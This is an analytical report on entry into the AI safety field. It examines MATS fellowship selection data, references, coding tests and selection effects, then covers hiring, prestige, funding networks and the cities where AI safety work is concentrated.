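Applicants could name two references. Mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of the 250 applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2 per cent of the other applicants. The analysis found a smaller gap for references from academics in AI, 11.3 per cent against 7.1 per cent. Applicants with a reference from an industry outside AI did worse than those without one.

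The comparison is a little unfair, because "everyone else" includes 412 people who had no references on file. Mentors ranked only three of them, and MATS had rejected many of them before it considered references. Excluding them raises the rate for everyone else to 8.9 per cent, which still leaves a large gap.

Confounding, where a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, is a bigger problem. People usually get a reference from a safety organisation by working there or by doing a project with someone who does. That work also earns them the full relevance multiplier and gives them something to show a mentor, so they might have done just as well without the reference. But mentors could read the references, and brief praise from a colleague they trusted might have decided the outcome.

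The analysis can't separate these explanations because, although it includes both the number and type of references, it doesn't compare applicants with similar research records. But the earlier stages weren't responsible for the whole gap. In the full pool, applicants whom mentors ranked were 16 percentage points more likely than the rest to have a safety reference. Among empirical applicants who had reached the mentors, the difference was still about 14 points.

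Newcomers without such a reference shouldn't read too much into this, since 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked didn't have one either.

MATS also asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order, and gave each answer a mark out of 100 for how closely it agreed with a reference ordering. The results rise steadily:

| Applicants, by agreement with the reference ordering | Average mark | Ranked by a mentor |
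|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Top fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

This mark isn't part of the scoring formula, so something else must connect it to the mentors' choices. Applicants who agree with the ordering may have read more about AI safety, which would improve the rest of their application too. They may also be better at reasoning about unfamiliar questions, or mentors may prefer people who share their views. Longer experience in the field doesn't look like the main explanation, because years of involvement predicted less than the mark did, and the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in predicted almost nothing.

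The analysis recommends keeping the question because it is "a cheap and effective screen". But a low mark could come from an applicant who has read very little or from one who has read a great deal and disagrees. A programme might reasonably reject the first as unprepared, but using the mark as a screen would also exclude the second.

People who had applied before also did better. According to the analysis, mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants. Some had presumably improved or become more familiar with the form since their last attempt, and people who did very badly the first time may not have tried again. MATS says earlier applications don't count against anyone and that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times, so a single rejection is weak evidence that someone is unsuited to the work.

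There is much less evidence on degrees. The analysis gives the education of applicants but not of those accepted, so it can't show whether applicants with doctorates had an advantage. The share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20 to 28 per cent over the four cohorts before summer 2026. The 2026 figures can't be compared with the earlier ones because their categories add up to only 75 per cent.

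### Who did well after getting in

Mentors later rate their fellows, so MATS can check whether the people who looked best on paper turned out to be the best researchers. The ratings cover how well fellows know their subject, carry out research and understand AI safety, and how committed they are to its aims. No ratings existed for the summer 2026 fellows when the analysis appeared, but there were some for the three previous cohorts.

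All three cohorts had taken the same commercial coding test, and people who did well on it were much more likely to get in. Among those admitted, however, the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in successive cohorts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The analysis therefore recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. MATS's winter 2027 round begins with a 20-minute reasoning test that needs no special preparation, but empirical applicants who get far enough still take a coding assessment of three to five hours.

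The rest of the application predicted the ratings only a little better. The analysis used the coding test, the fellow's level of education and a count of their skills as predictors. For the second and third cohorts it could also use reviewers' scores for qualities such as publication record and research independence. R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictors account for, was 0.08 for 57 fellows in the first cohort, 0.34 for 67 in the second and 0.26 for 55 in the third.

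Even these figures are probably too high. With about five predictors and 57 people, a regression on random numbers would give an average R² of about 0.09, so the 0.08 is no better than chance. The later cohorts had about nine predictors, for which chance alone would give 0.14 and 0.17. The reviewers' scores may well have added real information, but much of the variation could not have been predicted from the application.

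References from safety organisations were no better at predicting fellows' ratings. In the one cohort with suitable data, fellows with such a reference had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others, and the reference did not improve the prediction once reviewers' scores were included. Fellows with a reference from an academic in AI averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one. With only 86 fellows, neither difference is strong evidence.

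It would be easy to conclude that coding ability and education don't matter. That doesn't follow, because only people who got in have ratings. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme. Each is either good or bad at coding, and either good or bad at choosing research questions, and each strength would add exactly two points to their rating. The programme admits everyone with at least one strength:

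| Strengths | Applicants | Rating they would get | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and choosing questions | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Coding only | 100 | 6 | Yes |
| Choosing questions only | 100 | 6 | Yes |
| Neither | 790 | 4 | No |

Among all 1,000 applicants, good coders would average 6.2 and bad coders 4.2. Among the 210 who got in, good coders still average 6.2, but bad coders average 6.0, because all the bad coders who got in are good at choosing questions. Anyone who looked only at the fellows would think coding hardly mattered. If the programme then stopped testing for coding, it would let in people with neither strength, and the gap between good and bad coders would reappear.

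The same could be true of education. If MATS accepted people without doctorates only when they had other strengths, fellows with and without doctorates would receive similar ratings even if doctoral training was very useful. So the finding that education explains little among fellows may not hold for applicants. It does suggest that ranking fellows by their degrees would be a mistake.

The ratings themselves have faults. The analysis found that mentors' marks for the four qualities mostly rose and fell together, so each mentor may have been scoring one overall impression of a fellow rather than four separate qualities. Mentors may also be lenient with fellows they picked. Noisy ratings are hard to predict, even with a test that measures something important.

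Choosing at random among a few hundred plausible applicants would avoid most of these problems, since some people with low test scores would get in and receive ratings. But it would also assign volunteer mentors some people they didn't want.

### Who chooses the mentors

Because mentors make the final choice of fellows, whoever picks the mentors has considerable power over who enters the field. MATS calls its method a "chain of trust". It selects advisors, the advisors help it select mentors, and the mentors select fellows. This lets MATS's staff run a programme covering a dozen kinds of research without being experts in all of them.

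To choose mentors for winter 2024–25, MATS listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 agreed. They came from safety nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. The 87 people who applied to be mentors wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS had room for about 80. Typically four advisors rated each applicant out of ten. MATS accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it thought its advisors might be biased.

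MATS at first kept the advisors' names private so that they would speak freely. One critic objected that outsiders couldn't judge a chain of trust without knowing who was at the top, and that a list of facts such as "has worked at an AI company" told them very little. MATS later published the names of some advisors, which partly answers the objection, but outsiders still can't see how any advisor rated a particular mentor.

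The range of researchers this method selects depends on who the advisors and mentors are. An excellent applicant can still fail because no mentor works on their kind of problem, and a researcher with an unusual approach can't become a mentor unless some advisors think well of it. MATS reduces the risk of excluding unusual approaches by reserving places for mentors with middling ratings, but a researcher whom most advisors rate below 5 still has little chance.

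### Anthropic's fellowship and the competition elsewhere

Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which fellows work on projects its staff propose. It tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, and that it cares much more about their ability to do research than about credentials. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice to engineering students at the University of Southern California, lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement.

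More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 65 per cent of them have published work from it. Over 35 per cent of past fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic advert said that over 40 per cent had received an offer. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, from the technology jobs site Built In, put the share receiving offers at 25 to 50 per cent, depending on the cohort. These figures are compatible, since some people turn offers down.

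The fellowship is therefore a real way into a frontier lab for someone without a doctorate. But Anthropic doesn't say on its page for applicants how many it turns away or how many of its fellows have PhDs. As with its staff, the lack of a formal PhD requirement doesn't show how likely someone without one is to get in. The high rate of hiring afterwards is also partly a selection effect, since Anthropic picks people it might want to employ, watches them work for four months and hires the ones it likes. Some of them could probably have got a job there anyway.

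Other fellowships are about as hard to get into as MATS, or harder. Pivotal, which covers both technical research and policy, accepts around 3 per cent of applicants and says that similar programmes accept 1 to 5 per cent. SPAR, a mentored research programme that many people do before something more competitive, is easier to get into. In autumn 2025 it accepted 13 per cent of people who applied to one or two projects and 20 per cent of those who applied to three to five. Its most popular project drew 249 applications and its least popular drew five, so applicants who insist on a famous mentor face much more competition.

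However, acceptance rates are a poor guide to how good an applicant has to be, because the programmes attract different people. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts fellowships by how advanced they are and places Pivotal a step below MATS and Anthropic's programme. The author calls this placing "somewhat vibes based", but if it is roughly right, Pivotal is the easier programme even though it rejects a larger share of its applicants.

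Programmes also make mistakes. SPAR first told yeedrag that every project had rejected them. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and got in touch, which uncovered a misunderstanding about how the selection worked. In the end yeedrag got a place, but might not have if the mentors hadn't asked.

Most people who get into the more advanced AI safety fellowships have not done another one first. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the careers of 647 alumni of nine such fellowships. Only 12.4 per cent had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand, and 11.1 per cent did another one afterwards. At MATS, 15.1 per cent had done one before.

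Clay worked from alumni's profiles, and people may leave a junior programme off theirs once they have something better to list, so the true share of fellows with an earlier fellowship may be higher. Even if it were double, three quarters of fellows would have got in without one. An earlier fellowship might still be an advantage, since people who had done one may make up an even smaller share of applicants than of fellows.

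### What a fellowship adds

MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI safety. But it picks people who are already able and keen to do the work, and many of them might have entered the field without the fellowship.

Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, looked for better evidence at 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison between its participants and the people it rejected. Only two gave response rates for the surveys behind their claims. In a survey by MATS, one of the more open programmes, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this motivated are the most likely to have found another way into the field.

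Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes track the applicants who barely got in and those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should have nearly the same ability, so a difference in their careers 18 months later would mostly be due to the fellowship. This comparison wouldn't require programmes to reject good applicants at random, and they already have the scores.

This method doesn't cover the few exceptional fellows who may do most of the good. Thomas-Walters replies that exceptional people would have succeeded anyway. The cohorts are also small, so several programmes would need to pool their data. And the method needs a clear line between successful and unsuccessful applicants, which MATS doesn't have at its last stage, where each mentor makes a separate ranking. A MATS director replied that mentors decide who gets in, and that the best mentors will work only with the strongest applicants.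 MATS could still compare the 126 people who got offers in summer 2026 with those on the 63-person waiting list who never got a place, because mentors had wanted both groups.

The director also argued that MATS exists to get people into the field sooner, even if they would have entered it eventually. That is a reasonable aim for anyone who thinks powerful AI is a few years away. Measuring how long each group in the same comparison took to find a first job could show whether MATS achieves it.

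Alumni think they gained both training and a credential. When MATS asked what had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary and probably drew the more successful alumni, but they had no obvious reason to play down what they had learned. If they are right, a three-month fellowship can provide some of what a five-year doctorate does, including proof of having been selected.

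Employers benefit too, since a programme that has already sifted 2,000 applicants saves them a lot of work. But the credential loses value as more people acquire it. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. The whole field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders late that year and concluded that employers had become so selective that promising people couldn't get in.

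## Elite affiliations and personal references in hiring and grants

Employers have become this selective mainly because they are short of supervisors. MATS Research, reporting on those 23 interviews, found that a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the guidance suffers. Even organisations with money to spend therefore look for people who need little help. Hiring managers similarly reported in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that they struggle to find people who care about AI risk and can run their own work from the start.

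A CV is a poor guide to whether someone can work without supervision. According to MATS Research, employers put the most weight on having worked with the applicant or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trust, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. MATS has a stake in this finding, because such a recommendation is much of what its fellows hope to get. Its summary also gives the interviewer's impressions rather than a count.

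### From vacancy to offer

Some jobs are never open to outsiders. Frontier labs treat safety research and building safety measures into products as separate roles, and MATS Research found that they fill the second kind largely from their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. For jobs that are open, it helps if the employer has heard of the applicant. The 38 leaders of AI safety organisations surveyed in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) stressed publishing one's work, and also recommended going to events and getting to know people, especially in Washington. Events often require travel, whereas anyone with spare time can publish a blog post.

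According to *Experiences and learnings from both sides*, an older account of the AI safety job market, most technology companies in the field probably got more than 100 applications for each position. One organisation has since received 670 for a single job. One person would need 56 hours to read those at five minutes each, or less than six hours at 30 seconds each.

A familiar name probably helps most at this stage, because a hurried reader can recognise it at once. In the comments on Christopher Clay's *AI safety's talent pipeline* (2025), someone who has hired many people wrote that recruiters know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like. The commenter also recalled four good hires with less obvious backgrounds, and thought the team might well have missed two or three of them if whoever read their CVs hadn't understood what made them stand out.

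*Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, which dates from the time of GPT-3, includes an account from JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support. He found similar gaps when he talked to his job applicants, including some he had turned down. One had written that they belonged to a group that they had actually founded. Another had assumed that Hepburn would look them up online. A friend of either applicant would already have known these things.

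Work tests give unknown applicants their best chance to catch up. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, says in *Careers* that it usually uses some combination of a coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial that typically lasts about two days. It pays for the tests and the trial, subject to visa and other restrictions, and reimburses travel. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, wrote in *Our approach to recruiting a strong team* that it paid people to try out its tests before applicants saw them, and sometimes went through several versions in a year before it was satisfied.

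Contacts can help applicants prepare even when they have to take a test. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview* advises applicants to ask the recruiter, the hiring manager or anyone they know on the team what kinds of questions to expect. Everyone can ask the recruiter, which limits the advantage, but a friend on the team may give a franker answer.

How much references matter also depends on when the employer checks them. An employer who checks references after choosing a candidate can use them only to confirm or withdraw the offer. In the discussion of *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round*, about recruitment at the Effective Altruism Foundation, some people wanted to check references earlier, when deciding whom to invite to a trial. That would save time for everyone, including applicants with no real chance, but someone with weak references might never get to show what they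 can do.

### Why evaluators prefer people they know

Alex Altair, an independent researcher, recently recruited a team called Dovetail. He told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows and can message. When a stranger applies, his reaction is "Well, now I have to vet you."

Because vetting takes time and money, favouring recommended applicants can make sense even for an employer with no bias against strangers. A hypothetical organisation has 520 applicants, 20 of them recommended by trusted colleagues. Half of those 20 are strong, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. Everyone takes the same test, which 80 per cent of strong applicants and 10 per cent of weak ones pass.

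| Applicants | Number | Strong | Strong and pass | Weak and pass | Share of passes who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 20 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Unknown | 500 | 30 | 24 | 47 | 34% |

Three quarters of the strong people who pass are unknown to the organisation. But an unknown applicant who passes is more likely to be weak than strong, so an employer with one job to fill will tend to pick someone from the first row. The employer could instead give the 71 unknown people who passed a second test, equally accurate and with unrelated errors. About 24 would pass, and 80 per cent of those would be strong. A recommendation is therefore about as informative as one extra test here, and an employer who can run that test has much less reason to rely on recommendations.

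The example depends on recommended applicants being stronger. At MATS, applicants with a reference from a safety organisation got in far more often, but mentors did not clearly rate them higher afterwards. If only a fifth of recommended applicants were strong, one who passed would still have a one in three chance of being weak, and the shortcut would look less attractive.

Recommendations also vary in how useful they are to employers. One complaint in the MATS Research interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers want what MATS Research calls a calibrated reference, from someone whose standards they know. If a researcher has recommended five people to an employer and all five did well, the employer has reason to trust that researcher's praise for a sixth. A professor in another field may be just as honest and know the applicant better, but the employer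 has no past recommendations to compare the letter with. So a newcomer may be at a disadvantage because the employer doesn't know their referee's standards, even if the praise is the same.

Employers also worry more about making a bad hire than about missing a good one. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was generally better to lose someone who might have been a good fit than to hire without the right information. Hepburn noticed the same attitude among people who assess researchers, who must at least be able to justify their choices. Managers see a bad hire every day, but they rarely find out what became of the people they turned down.

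Hepburn thought this was especially hard on people who were "capable, but unassessably so". Someone may have learned a great deal from years of reading LessWrong, but can't put that on an application. An applicant who just misses one prestigious programme also has less to show when applying for the next, which resembles the accumulating advantage Merton described among scientists.

### Where people in the field studied

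In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people working, or interested in working, on what it considered priorities for the long-term future, of which AI safety was a major one. Sixty-one per cent of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities at some level, and 39 per cent had a doctorate or were doing one. Forty-four per cent had done their undergraduate degree at a top 15 university, compared with about 15 per cent in a broader survey of effective altruists a year earlier.

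Graduates of famous universities were about three times as common among the survey respondents Open Philanthropy chose as in the wider movement. They may have been more likely to do the work it valued, but Open Philanthropy suspected that whom its staff happened to know had also affected the result. This is a flaw in the survey, but it may also be one way these graduates gain influence. If staff at a major funder are more likely to know people from Oxford or MIT, those people have an advantage before they apply.

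A university's size also affects its share of respondents. About 7 per cent had been undergraduates at MIT and 8 per cent at each of Oxford and Cambridge, but MIT had roughly 4,500 undergraduates, while Oxford and Cambridge each had about 12,000. An MIT undergraduate was therefore about twice as likely to end up in the survey. Oxford's share of the graduate students was high partly because it housed two institutes that worked on these subjects, which attracted some people who were already interested in the field.

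Recruitment also explains some of the concentration. Effective altruists have put more effort into outreach at universities such as Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard, and early AI safety training developed around similar universities. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, took the 14 participants in an early mentoring programme from a course that organisers in Cambridge had set up. SERI, a group at Stanford, ran the interviews. An equally suitable student at a university with no such group might never have heard of the programme.

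None of these figures measures how often employers prefer a graduate of a famous university to an equally good applicant from elsewhere. In the comments on *On elitism in EA*, someone at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with ties to effective altruism, said they had noticed no link between going to Harvard or Oxford and doing well on its test tasks, getting hired or succeeding in the job. A colleague was surprised, and pointed out that five of the 12 people on its longtermism team had been to Yale, Oxford, Cambridge or Chicago.

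Both could be right. If 40 per cent of applicants came from such universities, a process that ignored education would produce about five out of 12. The way to settle it would have been to analyse the data, and the colleague asked whether anyone had.

### How prestige works among professors

Universities keep better records of their staff, so researchers know more about prestige in academic hiring. Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore (2015), in *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks*, examined more than 16,000 professors of business, computer science and history in the US and Canada. Clauset (2015), in *University hiring*, an article for general readers, reports that a quarter of the universities had trained 71 to 86 per cent of these professors, depending on the field.

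*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) looked at 295,089 professors in every field. About a fifth of American universities had trained 80 per cent of the professors with American doctorates. In mathematics and computing, only 13 per cent worked at a university more prestigious than the one where they got their doctorate.

The last figure partly reflects how prestige was defined. Wapman and colleagues counted a university as prestigious if other prestigious universities hired its graduates, and ranked universities so that as few people as possible appeared to move up. To test whether this explained the whole pattern, they randomly shuffled who hired whom while keeping the number of people each university trained and hired the same. The real hierarchy was steeper than the shuffled ones in 94 of 107 fields. Wapman and colleagues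 still warned against using the results to predict what will happen to any particular applicant, because individual outcomes vary so much.

A famous degree also doesn't distinguish applicants when everyone on the shortlist has one. *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025) tries to predict where nearly 2,000 American computer scientists would get their first faculty jobs. Predictions based on the rank of their doctoral programme and their publication record improved significantly when data on their co-authors was added. The study included only people who became professors, so it can't show what kept others out. But it fits AI safety employers' statements that they learn more from the people an applicant has worked with than from where the applicant studied.

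Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, asked whether prestigious universities make people more productive or just hire productive people. They followed 2,453 computer scientists at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the US and Canada, and paired people of similar age, gender, specialism and postdoctoral training. In some pairs, both people worked at similarly prestigious universities, but one had earned a doctorate at a more prestigious university than the other. In others, both had similar training and early records, but one had got a job at a more prestigious university.

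| Difference within the pair | Extra papers in the first five years | Extra citations |
|---|---|---|
| One trained at a more prestigious university | No significant difference | 301 |
| One works at a more prestigious university | 5.1 | 344 |

A more prestigious doctorate brought more citations but no more papers, which looks like an effect of reputation or contacts. A more prestigious workplace brought more of both. People hired into the better jobs had published only slightly more beforehand, and prestigious departments did not get rid of less productive staff any faster than other departments. Way and colleagues concluded that most of the difference came from the workplace itself.

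Pairs varied a lot around the averages, and the person with the more prestigious job published more in only 57 per cent of them. The matching also can't rule out that hiring committees saw something outside the publication record, such as better letters of recommendation. If those letters were accurate, selection would explain more of the gap than Way and colleagues thought.

Much of the benefit of working at a prestigious institution may come from the colleagues there. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied 198,202 mid-career researchers in six scientific and medical fields. Those outside the top institutions had 40 per cent fewer citations than those at top institutions who worked in the same field and had started publishing in the same year. Among researchers who also had similar numbers and kinds of co-authors,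 the citation gap fell to 20 per cent, and the gap in the number of papers disappeared.

They also looked at people who, in their first five years, had written a paper with a senior researcher whose work was unusually likely to be highly cited. About 40 per cent of these people were among the most cited 5 per cent of their field by mid-career, compared with 16 per cent of the others. Senior researchers presumably choose promising juniors, so working with them doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, people without such a co-author did worse at both elite and ordinary institutions, which suggests that a good collaborator can partly make up for being at a less famous university.

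### What a frontier lab supplies

Frontier labs now have a standing in AI safety similar to that of the top universities. Their staff have computing power that universities lack, and may also have access to unreleased models and to colleagues who know how the models were built. Some work can only be done inside these labs. For example, MATS Research concluded that outsiders can't properly study how to add a safety measure to a commercial model without making the model worse in other ways, which is the problem Shah's team faces with Gemini.

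However, access varies widely within a company. Some lab employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, said researchers without access to the models can feel that their work is less relevant, whether or not it is. People may therefore give an employer's name too much credit if they assume that a lab employee has seen the best evidence on a question.

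How much a lab affiliation should count depends on the claim. If a researcher says that a safety measure works on a company's main model, having tested it on that model is a large part of the evidence. If the researcher is making a theoretical argument, or reporting an experiment on a model anyone can download, others can check the work, so the affiliation adds very little. Working at a lab can also make some claims harder to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that people avoided projects they didn't expect the company to let them publish. Another former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

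Studying people who leave a lab can partly separate the two advantages, because they lose access to the unreleased models but keep the name on their CV. Some have done very well outside. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and Jacob Hilton left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. But former employees also keep what they learned and the people they met, so their success isn't due to the name alone. Comparing pairs, as Way and colleagues did, would be more informative. Each pair could be two researchers with equally good records, one of whom took a lab job while the other turned one down.

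### Who pays for the work

AI safety nonprofits rely on donors close to effective altruism partly because American government agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment research, according to Transformer. The largest sum it reports is from Coefficient Giving, which gave nonprofits, universities and individual researchers more than $205 million for work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025, or roughly $100 million a year.

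That total doesn't show what share of the field's money comes from one source, but Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer itself. It also supports MATS, as do the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. So two of the organisations that have described the field's closed networks most fully get money from inside them. This makes their criticism more credible, but they may also have left things out.

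The personal ties are close too. METR has hired former employees of Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith, but the ties create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

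Having several funders helps an applicant only if they decide separately. If five funders each have a 30 per cent chance of supporting a project, and their decisions are unrelated, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If all five follow the same adviser's recommendation, the chance stays at 30 per cent. Real funders fall somewhere in between, and the more they rely on the same referees, the closer the applicant's chance gets to 30 per cent.

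Independent researchers have long said that recommendations matter for grants. Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for the AI Safety Camp programme, said in the GPT-3-era interviews that it was hard to get funding without a personal recommendation. He wanted to set up a centre in the EU partly to assess people outside the social circles of the US and UK. Yet he also thought a first research grant was easy to get, perhaps meaning for people with the right recommendation, and that long-term support outside a lab was harder to find.

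Grant applicants usually describe their project and what they would do without the money. The second answer is meant to help direct grants to people who couldn't do the work otherwise, but one former grant recipient pointed out that it can also count against the most resourceful applicants, who always have a good backup plan. Hepburn knew people who had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports individuals, received no feedback and decided never to apply again. He also found that people put off applying, so he started suggesting that they just write a draft.

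Another interviewee thought funders were far too cautious. Only about 200 people worked on alignment at the time, so the weakest 5 per cent were only ten people, and they argued that funding too many poor researchers could hardly be the field's problem. This argument was stronger then than it is now that fellowships train about 2,000 people a year. It also leaves out the time senior researchers would have to spend on the extra people, which MATS Research found to be scarcer than money.

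### The complaints, and the replies

*The Cost of a Closed Loop* is an angry account by a pseudonymous product designer who spent a year trying to enter the overlap between AI safety and animal welfare. One organisation rejected the designer three times in nine months, then used its fundraising material to describe a product the designer had built, and later asked for volunteer help with graphics. An introductory technical course rejected the designer and recommended its non-technical version, which also rejected the designer two days later. Another programme reversed a rejection without explanation after the designer asked for feedback. The designer also saw the same people move from fellow to facilitator to founder.

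This is one person's account, and the organisations couldn't respond because the designer didn't name them. A better candidate could explain why an organisation that admired the product didn't give its creator a place, but not why it was willing to use the product to raise money while offering its creator only unpaid work.

The designer also suspects that referrals favour men, because the movement is about 70 per cent male and three in four people refer someone of their own gender. But the share of men among the people referred could be above or below 70 per cent, depending on how often each gender refers its own. If men and women both do so 75 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of the people referred will be men. If men refer men 90 per cent of the time and women refer women 40 per cent of the time, the average is still about three in four, but 81 per cent of the people referred will be men.

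At one AI safety organisation that rejected the designer, two of the 31 technical staff were women. Assuming gender made no difference to hiring, the chance of two or fewer women would be about 1 in 450 if 29 per cent of qualified applicants were women, and about 1 in 7 if 15 per cent were. Outsiders can't tell whether the organisation treated women unfairly or few women applied unless they know who applied. If few did, recruiting through friends could be the reason.

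Experienced people from other professions say instead that employers in the field can't assess their work history. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including eight hours of tests. Another, who had spent more than 20 years in public health, heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. Some employers ask about events and programmes that only somebody already in the community would have attended. These questions may be meant to check that applicants care about the work, but the answers also depend on how long an applicant has known people in the community.

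Clay complains in *AI safety's talent pipeline* that most routes into the field are for researchers, even though leaders say they need other people more. In a survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism said the most valuable skills were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement. Yet Clay knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and only three for people who didn't want to do research. None of those three accepted more than 2 per cent of applicants. Many of the field's non-research jobs therefore go to people who were first selected as researchers.

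To illustrate, Clay compares two candidates for a senior job managing people. One did MATS, became a researcher and was promoted to research manager. The other has an MBA and years of management experience at a technology company, and came to AI safety mid-career. Clay thinks many employers would see the first as more committed to the field's aims, even if the second had made real sacrifices to join it.

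The commenter who had hired many people would also choose the first candidate, but for a different reason: they thought a researcher can learn to manage people adequately, while someone without technical training can't easily learn enough to decide which research matters. They set a low bar for commitment and had hired people who seemed less committed than either of Clay's candidates. A former civil servant agreed, and described teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out.

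This is a good reply for jobs that involve choosing between research projects. It is much weaker for jobs in operations, communications or government relations, where the technical person is the one who would need training. The same commenter also disputed Clay's reading of the survey, arguing that leadership and policy expertise aren't the same as management, and that people were already putting a lot of effort into training policy experts.

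Gatekeepers can fairly say that they have hundreds of applicants, few people to supervise them and a lot to lose from a bad choice. Work tests do help employers hire people they don't know. One organisation found that several candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in a trial, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. But leaving a post empty also does harm, especially for employers who believe that powerful AI is only a few years away, because eight months spent choosing a manager is a large part of the time they think they have left.

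Some employers told MATS Research that they wanted to run four-week trials purely to assess people, which would let them try out four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship does. But candidates with jobs or families would find it hard to take four weeks off, and few candidates would finish a trial with research worth showing to another employer. Other employers wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research judgement and independence. That would make a reference easier to interpret for an employer who had never met the mentor, but it wouldn't help people who hadn't found a mentor.

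## Location: the Bay Area, London and everywhere else

Most mentors work in a few cities, where they are easiest to meet. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the main hubs, where many AI safety organisations and researchers are close together. Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge are smaller hubs.

### Where the work is

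Nobody seems to count AI safety staff by city. The closest substitute is a snapshot of the 80,000 Hours job board, from 2024 or earlier, in *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*. Of 112 jobs in AI safety and policy, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 in London and 35 elsewhere or remote. Vacancies show where employers are growing, which may differ from where people already work, and one large company can account for most of them.

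Anthropic and OpenAI are in San Francisco, and many of the nonprofits are in Berkeley, including METR and FAR.AI. London has Google DeepMind's headquarters, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 31 staff at METR, 15 at FAR.AI and 19 at Apollo. Washington matters mainly for policy work.

The AI Security Institute recruits more than its size relative to the labs might suggest. Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers safety and security adverts on the 80,000 Hours board over the three years to March 2026. Anthropic placed 253 of them and the institute 215. Some adverts covered several vacancies and others appeared twice, so these aren't numbers of hires. Still, someone with the right to work in Britain can apply to a major employer besides DeepMind.

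Many smaller groups share offices. Constellation, a research centre that fills five floors of a building in downtown Berkeley, hosts over 200 people a week from dozens of organisations, according to its job advert *Program Coordinator (UX)*. That equals almost a fifth of the 1,100 full-time staff the field had in 2025, though the field has grown since and some of the 200 may work on AI safety only part-time. London has a similar office called LISA, and San Francisco has one called Mox.

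Research papers come from a much wider area than jobs do. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to identify safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences. Of the 954 papers from 2026 that it could check, only 150 were linked to a safety organisation, programme or funder on its list. The method misses some links, but most of the other authors probably work at universities and companies with no connection to the Berkeley offices. Mila, an institute in Montreal, led 46 safety papers between 2019 and 2026, two fewer than MATS, although the classifier tended to overcount Mila's papers. Yet *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* cites Montreal as a city with plenty of technical talent but no hub.

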